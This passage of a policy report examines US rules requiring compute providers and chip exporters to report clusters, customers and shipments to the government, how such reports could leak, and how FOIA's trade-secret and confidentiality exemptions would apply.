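# Protecting commercially sensitive compute-provider reports held by government

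## Compute-provider reports and the rules that have asked for them

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure the total arithmetic a job takes in operations, and the speed of a set of machines in operations per second. A training run, in which a model learns from data, can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Those chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), work together in networked groups called clusters.

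Few organizations own machines on that scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent theirs out through cloud services. Some AI developers build clusters for themselves, and colocation companies supply a building, power and cooling for a tenant's chips. "Compute provider" covers any company that owns or rents out large clusters, but some of these companies know much more than others about what happens on their sites. A cloud company has a contract and usage records for each customer, while a colocation company may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips, according to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, in The Jakarta Post.

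A compute-provider report is information that a company supplying computing power must give a government about its clusters, chips, customers or large training runs. Governments want these reports partly because chips are physical and countable, while a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. Officials trying to learn who could be building a powerful AI system can start by finding out who has the machines. US officials also want to stop Chinese companies from renting, in third countries, the chips that export rules bar them from buying. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and industrial surveys, has done most of the work. BIS began with its survey powers, but since the change of president in 2025 it has relied on export controls, and the reports it now collects are quite different from those it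 first planned.

### The 2023 order and the first survey

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from two groups (Federal Register, 2024). Developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks dangerous to national security or public safety, had to report their current and planned training, the security around it, who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report that fact, the cluster's location and its total computing power.

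The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defense. BIS tied the Act to AI by arguing that arms makers were already building AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity products. It said the government therefore had to find out how many companies could supply the most capable models, and whether those models were reliable and hard to attack.

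On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, such models. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the survey as a pilot. BIS held sensitive answers from the survey before it had a standing rule on how companies should file them. The survey went to model developers, so it probably did not cover a cloud company with a huge cluster but no model of its own.

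### The September 2024 proposal

BIS then tried to turn the one-off survey into a permanent duty. Its proposed rule, published on 11 September 2024, would have applied to any US person or company, including foreign branches, that crossed either of two lines or planned to do so within six months:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

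A cluster exactly at the hardware threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full theoretical speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, and at a third of it the same run would take about five weeks. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, working at 16-bit precision. The order had set a provisional hardware test that counted only machines in a single data center, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. The proposal raised the network speed and dropped the single-site condition, so a company could not have avoided the duty to report by spreading one fast-linked cluster over neighboring buildings.

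Each quarter, a company over either threshold would email BIS a notice of the relevant activities it planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover activities planned through 15 October. BIS would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would then have 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to respond to any follow-up. A company that later fell below both thresholds would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

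So the sensitive material would mostly have been in companies' answers to BIS's questions rather than in their notices. As in the order, the topics BIS listed were training activity and its security, custody of the weights, red-team results, and anything else bearing on safety or national security. The list does not mention customers, but the questions "may not be limited to" those topics, so BIS could have asked a cloud company about its customers without changing the rule.

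BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if all 15 had filed. In 2024 virtually every model in use fell below the training threshold, but the largest runs have since gone well past it, so the same rule would cover more companies today. A small number of filers makes secrecy harder, because even an anonymized total may point to one company.

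BIS acknowledged that the information would be "extremely sensitive," asked the public how it should collect and store it, and promised confidential treatment under the Defense Production Act. Yet the draft text had companies report their plans for the next six months by ordinary email to a shared BIS address.

### The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers

A separate Commerce Department proposal, published on 29 January 2024, would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers and the people who own them, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's purchase could result in the training of a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. Each report would have included the customer's name, contact and payment details,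 an estimate of the number of operations in the training run, and its expected start and end dates.

This is the only American proposal discussed here that would have put a customer's name, the size of its training run and the run's schedule in one document. Its identity checks rested on an older order, which President Trump signed in January 2021 to counter malicious cyber activity. Its duty to report training runs came from Executive Order 14110.

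### What the revocation ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

Revoking the order ended its own reporting duties. It did not by itself require BIS to return or destroy the survey answers, so companies that had replied in early 2024 could not assume BIS no longer held their information. The September 2024 proposal was not yet binding, and the order directing BIS to write it was gone, but the revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act. The cloud-customer proposal was also unfinished. The revocation removed the basis for its training reports but not the 2021 order behind its identity checks. Neither proposal appears to have become a binding rule since.

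In January 2025, under President Biden, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, in the same document that created the reporting duties now in force.

### The rule in force since November 2026

That document, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", is an interim final rule, so it binds companies now, while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. Its stated aim is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule's official term for AI is "super intelligence", but it covers the same chips and models.

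The central provision requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips or servers to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier has reason to know that the site gives more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, less than one percent of the hardware that would have made a cluster reportable under the 2024 proposal. The data center can also need authorization if it begins serving such customers after the chips arrive. Sites that were already serving them must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027, according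 to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

The reporting duty comes from a different part of the rule, which requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt, but only if someone files monthly reports under the new Section 743.10. The National Law Review (2026) lists what these reports must contain. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a further filing for data centers whose restricted customers use the chips only for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts for users. Suppliers to these data centers can skip the license if they submit details to BIS, although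 Katten warns that the rule's preamble seems to contradict this and advises checking first. BIS's *Part 743*, as it stood in March 2026, also includes an older report from chip factories.

| Filing | Who files | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly report, Section 743.10 | The exporter, or whoever re-exports or transfers the chips | First business day of the month after the transaction | Parties and their ultimate parents; destination and any additional end users; export classification; product name and stock number; TPP; quantity; date |
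| Recommender-system filing, Section 744.24 | The supplier claiming the exclusion | When relying on the exclusion | Customer; total TPP provided; checks made on the customer |
| Chip-factory report, Section 743.9 | The factory, for certain chip designers | Quarterly, within 30 days of the period's end | Designer's name and contact; customer-vetting form; product names; quantities sold |

On the monthly schedule, the first Section 743.10 reports fell due on 1 December 2026, for shipments made in the last days of November.

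These are not quite compute-provider reports in the sense of the 2023 order, because the duty to report falls on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In many cases, a chip or server vendor will therefore be reporting on the cloud company that buys from it. The cloud company files for itself when it moves its own chips into or within one of the five countries. In both cases the report covers a compute provider's hardware. Nothing in the published list of report contents concerns training runs, model weights or safety tests, and a cluster in Texas generates no monthly report. However, the monthly duty applies to individual shipments and includes product names and dates, whereas the 2024 proposal would have covered a handful of giant clusters. The list of countries may grow, since the Secretary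 of Commerce can designate more of them, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

Customer information mostly goes through the supplier instead. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier must "obtain and be able to provide" enough information about a foreign data center's customer checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control any of its customers. If the data center refuses, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. A January 2026 Federal Register rule on licenses for chips going to China already required buyers to screen for unauthorized remote users. The November rule goes further by requiring the data center to share its customer checks with its supplier, which must be ready to show the results to BIS.

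The rule's legal basis is debatable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, since the seller ships nothing to the customer. It also notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new authority. Both points bear mainly on the license requirement for rented access. The monthly reports look less exposed to a challenge because they accompany physical shipments of chips, which BIS has long regulated.

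Malaysia plans a law that would require data centers to report their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import that fall under US export controls. The government expects to put the bill before Parliament in 2027, and Tan has urged it to set up a secure and confidential reporting channel first.

### Three ways the information can get out

Once a government holds a report, the contents can reach a competitor or a foreign state through lawful release, an insider, or theft.

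Lawful release means that an official discloses the information with legal authority. The recipient may be a court, a congressional committee or a member of the public who has filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone obtain federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The president may also permit disclosure of survey answers collected under the Defense Production Act on finding that secrecy would be contrary to the national defense.

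Insiders, the officials and contractors with legitimate access, may pass a report to a journalist or a rival, trade on its contents, or make a mistake. To prevent one kind of mistake, BIS encouraged companies commenting on the 2024 proposal to scan a paper copy of the public version of their comments instead of blacking out text in a digital file, because a faulty redaction could let readers recover the hidden words.

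Reports can be stolen by someone with no right of access, such as a foreign intelligence service that breaks into an agency's network or intercepts a filing in transit. Disclosure law does not stop a thief, who also doesn't have to request records one at a time, as a FOIA requester does. An intruder who copies a mailbox full of monthly reports gets a record of every shipment by every supplier. This makes aggregation risk serious, meaning the risk that many reports held together reveal more than any one of them does. An intruder could also target chip vendors, which under the November rule will hold some of the same customer information on their own systems, outside any agency's control.

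## What a report reveals about customers, training scale and timing

The damage from a leak depends on which parts of a report get out. In a hypothetical report, a cloud company tells the government that a customer, Lab A, will use a cluster of 10^20 operations per second at a named data center from June to August. The cluster runs on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the company also describes how it protects the building, the network and the model weights. US officials have asked for each of these six fields, or proposed to, but no single rule has listed them all.

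| Field | Entry in the invented report | Where officials asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Lab A | January 2024 proposal, for foreign customers |
| Scale | 10^20 operations per second | 2023 order |
| Dates | 1 June to 29 August | January 2024 proposal, for training runs |
| Location | A named data center | 2023 order |
| Chip type | Nvidia H100 | November 2026 rule, for shipments to five countries |
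| Security measures | Guards, access controls, protection of the weights | September 2024 proposal |

### Estimating the model from the cluster

A reader can estimate the size of Lab A's model from the cluster and the dates, although the report doesn't include it. At 35 percent of its peak speed, a plausible rate for a real training run, the cluster performs 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^24 a day. It passes 10^26 operations after 33 days, in the first week of July, and reaches about 2.7 × 10^26 after 90 days.

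The 35 percent is a guess. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the largest clusters, uses 40 percent, which would bring the total to 3.1 × 10^26. At 25 percent it would be 1.9 × 10^26. Any of these totals lets a reader compare the model with its peers. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI models and data centers from public evidence, puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations and xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26. The largest run on Epoch AI's list of key findings is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. The newest models are probably larger, since training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. A rival would conclude that Lab A is training a large model but isn't trying to use more compute than the leaders this summer.

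A reader can also use the dates in the invented report to estimate when Lab A will release the model, before the training run has started or a release has been announced. Outsiders usually have to work backwards from a release. The supercomputer study, for example, subtracts the training time from a model's publication date to estimate roughly when training began. In the invented report, training ends in late August, and Lab A must then fine-tune and test the model. A release in the fall is a reasonable guess, though those last steps can take weeks or months.

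The estimate could also be wrong because Lab A may not use the whole cluster to train one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If Lab A works the same way, training its finished model will take far fewer than 2.7 × 10^26 operations. If it trains the model across several clusters at once, training will take more.

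### Customer and scale

A leak can do commercial harm by letting a competitor or investor profit at the expense of the provider or Lab A. It can also do security harm by making it easier to steal the model, sabotage the site or evade export controls.

The customer's name matters mainly for commercial reasons. A rival provider that knows Lab A's booking ends in August can make an offer in July. A trader can use the name to judge how much a listed cloud company depends on one client. For the biggest labs, though, the name is often public already. When SpaceX filed to go public in May 2026, its prospectus named Anthropic as a customer at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic's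 prospectus, published in October, lists eight partners by name, with a dollar figure for each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

A report naming Anthropic as a customer would therefore reveal little new. It would reveal a good deal if it named a start-up that files nothing with securities regulators, or a foreign company that would rather not disclose where it rents. Even with the large labs, outsiders often cannot tell who is using a given building. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group studies data centers, describes the rental arrangement at any one site as "often secret".

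Training scale is the field a rival lab would most like to see, and developers disclose it less and less. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 models with published weights against 24 standard disclosure criteria. Only two met the criterion for compute used in the final training run, and only two met the criterion for development time. Some others published only partial figures, such as GPU-hours. Developers that keep their weights private have even less reason to publish such numbers.

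Epoch AI, an outside research group, estimates AI companies' computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. It puts Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million, and OpenAI's at about 1.7 million. Lab A's cluster is equivalent to about 50,500 H100s. If Lab A were as big as OpenAI, the report would cover about 3 percent of its compute and barely improve on the public estimate. But a competitor who saw the report would learn nearly all of Lab A's capacity if it were a small company with one cluster.

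A run of 2.7 × 10^26 operations would no longer stand out. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations to February 2025 and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

The rival lab and the rival provider are often the same company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic and compete with it. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its compute needs and use that insight in their own plans. Each supplier already knows what Anthropic rents from it, but a leaked set of reports would also show it what Anthropic rents from the others.

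### Dates

The start and end dates are probably the most valuable commercial information in the report until Lab A releases the model, after which they are worth very little. A competitor who expects the model in the fall could bring its own launch forward, or delay a price cut until it would hurt Lab A most. A trader could buy or sell before the announcement.

Public sources reveal little about when training runs start and end. Company filings give the start and end dates of rental contracts, which run for years, but contain little about individual runs. Unusually, the SpaceX prospectus disclosed in May 2026 that Grok 5 was "currently being trained" at Colossus II, but the passage gives no start date, end date or size. Satellite images show when a building gets its roof, which can be months before or after any particular run. A reader who knew only that Lab A had started a run in June could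 estimate that it would probably finish within about nine months, while the provider's report would narrow that to a week. The nine-month estimate comes from Epoch AI's calculation that longer runs don't make economic sense, because chips and methods improve in the meantime.

A foreign intelligence service could also use the dates to time a theft of the model's weights. Between June and August the partly trained weights are on the machines Lab A rents, but by October Lab A may have moved them.

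### Location, chips and security measures

Large data centers are hard to hide because their chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits outside, on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's analysts count the fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove and convert that into the power the computers draw. They check the result against building and air-quality permits, and their power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 percent of the time. Epoch AI's database launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites and now covers 96, mostly in the United States but also in countries such as Malaysia. The largest by computing power, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 22 times as many as Lab A's cluster.

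Anyone with a modest budget can track a large AI data center with satellite imagery. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends the method for checking compliance with future AI agreements. A state with its own satellites can presumably do it better. So an address in a government file reveals nothing new about a site like Colossus 2.

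Smaller sites are less likely to be publicly known. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, and warns that it can miss data centers below 100 megawatts. Lab A's cluster would draw about 43 megawatts with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, and more with older H100s, though probably still less than 100. If the cluster has a small building to itself, the report may be the only document that connects the building to AI, and would almost certainly be the only one that connects it to Lab A. That connection matters mainly for security, because a spy who wants Lab A's weights has to know where they are, while a competitor has little use for the address.

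A rival provider can use the chip type to help work out prices. SpaceX's prospectus also disclosed that Google would pay it $920 million a month from October 2026. The investment newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, put the hardware at 110,000 GPUs and calculated a price of about $11.50 per GPU per hour, near the top of the market. That calculation needed both the fee and the chip count. Lab A's chip count can be calculated from the chip type and the cluster's speed, but the result depends on which number format the provider used to measure speed. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the cluster holds about 50,500 chips if the provider counted 8-bit operations and twice as many if it counted 16-bit ones. Someone who knew the format and learned Lab A's monthly bill could calculate the provider's price.

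Early access to a lab's hardware plans could also be valuable to traders. Anthropic's prospectus lists Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, but not how the company divides its work among them. Shares in Broadcom, Anthropic's largest infrastructure partner in 2026, rose 3 percent on the day Anthropic published the prospectus, and Forlini attributed the rise to the news. This is weak evidence, since it is one day's movement in one share price.

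Hardly anything is public about security measures. Companies do not publish who monitors the network at a given site, how they encrypt model weights or which doors have guards. An honest answer to the questions BIS proposed in 2024 would have included weaknesses. A competitor might use that information to embarrass the provider, but an intelligence service could use it to plan a theft until the company changed its defenses. Of the six fields, this one adds the most to what outsiders already know, and disclosing it would do the most harm to security.

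### The 2021 request for chipmakers' customer lists

Companies have fought over a similar request before. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department sent a questionnaire to firms across the semiconductor industry. In its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked chipmakers to list the three largest customers for each product and each customer's share of that product's sales. It also asked for the previous month's sales, the order backlog, the days of stock on hand and how each company divided scarce chips among its buyers. Firms had to file through the government's public comment website, with a confidential version under a file name beginning "BC" and a public version under one beginning "P".

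Answering the U.S. request for supply chain information was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the White House might invoke the Defense Production Act if companies held back (The Japan Times, 2021). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, replied that it would not hand over "confidential client information" (Caixin, *Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information*, 2021). Taiwan's government was ready to support the company (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Refuses To Disclose Clients' Data to the U.S. Govt*). Lawmakers in Taiwan and South Korea also objected (SupplyChainBrain, *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data*, 2021). South Korea's industry minister, Moon Sung-wook, indicated that his country's chipmakers, of which Samsung is the largest, would probably submit minimal data (iPhone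 in Canada, *Apple Supplier TSMC Responds to US Request for Supply Chain Information*).

The two sides compromised. Windows Central's *Chipmakers share data with U.S. government to combat global chip shortage* reported that TSMC answered the questionnaire without customer-specific information and that South Korean companies negotiated over how much to share. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2022) received more than 150 responses and published findings as medians, which do not require customer names. For example, buyers' median demand was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019.

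The companies' motives are hard to separate. Some feared leaks of trade secrets, in the everyday sense of facts that are valuable because nobody else has them. Others worried about what the US government itself would do with the answers. Shen's *US demand for chip supply data from TSMC, Samsung, Apple, others* describes industry watchers in China who expected Washington to use the data to target Chinese firms with sanctions. Refusing also carried little risk while the request remained voluntary. Still, TSMC answered the questionnaire, though it withheld information about its customers. A cloud company would be in the same position, because it would file the report but much of the secret information would belong to Lab A, which would have to rely on someone else to argue for its confidentiality.

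### Megaspeed and suspected Chinese intelligence

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out at sites across Southeast Asia, including to large Chinese firms such as Alibaba. According to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China*, Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had become the region's biggest buyer of Nvidia chips and that the US government was investigating whether it had smuggled some into China. In November 2026 the New York Times alleged that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, to get close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and gather information about Nvidia's most advanced GPUs. ChinaTechNews's *Beyond Nvidia* (2026) adds that the relationship was meant to help Beijing obtain restricted chips. On 23 November the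 Commerce Department put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

On 12 November Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a Chinese spy. International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA Introduced Alibaba to Alleged Chinese Spy Alice Huang* reported that Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, though police there warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Huang left the company in August 2025.

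Even if the allegation is true, the target was Nvidia and its chips, and none of these accounts describes an attempt to obtain government-held records. The case suggests only that a foreign intelligence service may think it worthwhile to cultivate people to learn about advanced chips and who can supply them. Government files hold some of the same information and may be an easier source.

The investigation also suggests that smugglers, as well as competitors and spies seeking model weights, could use such records. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The monthly reports and license applications under the November 2026 rule will give BIS similar details without a request. A smuggler who saw either set of files would learn which shipments BIS could trace to a final user and which it had lost track of. That leak would harm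 the export controls but not Lab A or its provider, so a company deciding what to mark as confidential might not think to protect the information.

### Many reports together

Aggregation risk arises because a harmless fact in one record can reveal something sensitive when combined with another record. Bloomberg's reporters showed this in November 2026 using routine-looking loan papers. A Chinese company had borrowed 96 million yuan with a server rack in a Shanghai data center as collateral, and the papers included the rack's serial number. The reporters entered the number into a public warranty database, which showed that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack and that the model matched Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 chips that require a US license to ship to China. Nvidia's shares fell as much as 2.6 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used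 at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

The trail stopped there because Gigabyte would not say who had bought the rack. A file listing shipments by seller, product, buyer and date could have helped trace the rack further. BIS wants such a file for that purpose, but any file useful enough to do this would also be worth stealing.

A second report would similarly change what a competitor could infer about Lab A. Suppose another provider reports a cluster of 4 × 10^20 operations per second for Lab A from October to March. Running at 35 percent of peak for 180 days, that cluster would perform about 2.2 × 10^27 operations, eight times as many as the summer run. A competitor who had seen only the first report would have expected Lab A's main model in the fall. With both reports, the summer run would look like a test, and the competitor would expect the main model in the middle of the following year.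 The first provider would also learn from the second report that its customer is leaving.

With reports from every provider over several quarters, a reader could replace Epoch AI's wide ranges for each lab with totals. The reader could also infer from a half-year gap in a lab's filings that it had probably stopped training large models or moved abroad. Published totals across providers would still reveal information about individual providers. If three providers together have 9 × 10^20 operations per second and one of them owns 5 × 10^20, it knows that the other two share the remaining 4 × 10^20. If there are only two providers, each can work out the other's figure exactly.

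Combining reports can also change the kind of harm that disclosure would cause. One provider's dates and prices are useful to its competitors for a few months. A complete set of reports would show where every large American lab keeps its unfinished models, in which months, and behind what defenses, and a foreign intelligence service could use that information to choose targets.

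## Trade secrets and the Freedom of Information Act

A rival could request the hypothetical report on Lab A under FOIA without giving a reason. The main exemption for business information, Exemption 4, covers trade secrets. It also covers commercial or financial information that an agency gets from a person or company and that is privileged or confidential. Exemption 3 could also apply if a separate law forbade disclosure, and Exemption 1 if the government had classified the report. If neither applies, as assumed here, the outcome depends on Exemption 4.

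### The request and the provider's objection

A law firm could write to BIS in September and ask for every cluster report that companies have filed that year. The firm does not have to name its client, so the cloud company may never learn which competitor is behind the request. BIS has 20 working days to answer, a deadline that agencies often miss. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for records on a muscular dystrophy drug in December 2016, sued in May 2017, and had received about 45,000 pages, some with redactions, by December 2017. The fight over the redactions lasted until August 2022, when the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for the agency in *Seife v. FDA* (Chin, 2022).

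When BIS may have to disclose confidential information from the report, a 1987 executive order requires it to first notify the cloud company that filed the report and give that company time to object. Lab A would learn of the request only if BIS chose to tell it or if the rental contract required the cloud company to pass the notice on.

If a company ignores the notice, the government may release its reports. In 2022 the Labor Department announced that it had received a request for thousands of federal contractors' workforce reports, which count employees by job category, sex and race. The department released the reports of every contractor that did not object and withheld 16,755 reports filed by the 4,141 that did, according to Judge Johnstone (2025) in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*.

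A good objection to disclosure consists of sworn facts. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* advises companies to explain under penalty of perjury how they keep the information private. Courts look at who inside the company can see it, whether documents carry restrictive markings, whether outsiders sign confidentiality agreements and whether the information is already public. They have rejected unsworn letters from companies and a FOIA officer's secondhand account of companies' confidentiality practices. The cloud company can swear that only a few named employees know who rents the cluster. It probably cannot swear to how Lab A handles its own training schedule, so it needs a statement from Lab A too.

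### Two meanings of "trade secret"

The cloud company's lawyers will probably want to call the whole report a trade secret, and in an ordinary lawsuit they might be right. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the 2016 law that lets companies sue in federal court over stolen secrets, covers almost any business information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people do not know it and could not easily find it out.

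The term "trade secret" is much narrower in FOIA cases. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the D.C. Circuit limited it to commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices that a company uses to make or process goods, and that result from innovation or substantial effort. The secret must also bear a "direct relationship" to production. Before that ruling, courts had mostly used a 1939 definition that covered nearly any information giving a business an advantage. The D.C. Circuit's FOIA rulings carry unusual weight because it is the federal appeals court in Washington, where any requester may file suit. The Tenth Circuit adopted the narrow definition in 1990, reasoning that the broad one would make everything in Exemption 4's separate category of commercial information a trade secret.

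Courts applying the narrow test have accepted as trade secrets the amount of menthol in each brand of cigarette and the blueprints of an aircraft first built in 1935. They have rejected the features and performance of an airbag, which describe the finished product, and the size and quality of an ore deposit. In August 2026, a court let the Agriculture Department withhold parts of an accounting method and a production plan that Tyson Foods had submitted to get a climate-friendly label for its beef, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). The court held that the material was both a trade secret and confidential commercial information.

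A customer list can be a trade secret under the 2016 Act because it is valuable and companies guard it. Under FOIA it usually counts as commercial information rather than a trade secret, because it isn't used to make anything. When Congress was writing FOIA, a Senate committee gave "customer lists" as an example of what the exemption would cover.

Most of the report on Lab A belongs there too. The number of chips in a cluster is more like the size of an ore deposit than a manufacturing process. An unusual way of wiring the chips together might qualify as a trade secret, although it isn't clear that renting out computing time counts as producing goods. For everything else, BIS would have to show that the information is commercial or financial, came from a person outside the federal government, and is confidential.

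### What counts as commercial

Courts used to accept almost any business information as commercial, but two appeals courts have recently examined such claims more closely. In a case about execution drugs, Judge Pillard (2023) reviewed the Bureau of Prisons' refusal to identify the companies that supplied it with pentobarbital. The D.C. Circuit held that the information itself had to be commercial, even if disclosing it would have commercial consequences, and that the government had not explained how a company's name was commercial. The government won on its second attempt. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued Mar 31, 2024* (2024), a trial judge found that the names were commercial because they would reveal that the companies had sold a product or service to the government.

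The Labor Department lost its case over the workforce reports in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Johnstone, writing for the court, held that information is commercial if it was made to be sor if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Prices, inventories, lease terms and customers' identities all qualify. The department argued that headcounts reveal how much a contractor can produce. Allied Universal, for example, sells hours of security-guard time, so its number of guards limits what it can sell. The court found this link too indirect because the reports lacked wages, schedules and overhead costs, and it held that several years of indirect data were no more commercial than one year's.

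The government did not ask for reconsideration, and the ruling became final on 29 December 2025, according to *Ninth Circuit Decision On EEO-1 Reports Is In* (Mitchell, 2026). In February 2026 the Labor Department office that collects the reports told the requester it was releasing 16,771 of them, from 4,761 contractors that had objected (OFCCP, 2026).

Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, it matters who uses the cluster. A cloud company that reports renting Lab A 10^20 operations per second is describing the service it sells. A developer that builds a cluster for its own use has a weaker claim that its report is commercial, because its chips, like Allied Universal's guards, are one of several things that determine what it can eventually sell. The developer could reply that the D.C. Circuit has treated the number and types of animals a company imports as commercial information, and that a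 list of chips is very similar. The monthly shipment reports under the November 2026 rule are more clearly commercial, since they mostly record transactions.

Information about Lab A still counts as coming "from a person" when the cloud company supplies it, because the D.C. Circuit held in 1980 that the information need not concern the supplier's own affairs. The exemption usually does not cover the government's own work, but it does cover summaries and reworkings of a company's data. If a BIS analyst used the report to calculate that Lab A's run would take about 2.7 × 10^26 operations, the exemption would probably cover that figure. It probably would not cover the analyst's opinion of whether Lab A can be trusted with such a model, so BIS would need another exemption to withhold that opinion.

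### The meaning of "confidential"

FOIA does not define "confidential". In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that business information was confidential only if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in the future or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. In 1992 the court confined this test to information that companies were required to supply. For volunteered information, the agency only had to show that the company would not customarily make it public.

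Compute-provider reports are compulsory, so they would have faced the harder test under these rulings. Applying that test could be slow. The *National Parks* case went through two appeals and days of hearings, and the appeals court still sent it back for more evidence on the competition facing two park concession companies.

The Supreme Court rejected the test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Agriculture Department for the names and addresses of all stores that accept food stamps, and for each store's annual food-stamp sales. The department released the names and addresses but withheld the sales figures. After a two-day trial, a judge accepted that the figures would help competitors but could not say that the harm would be "substantial", and so ordered the department to release them. The department did not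 appeal, so a grocers' trade association took over the case.

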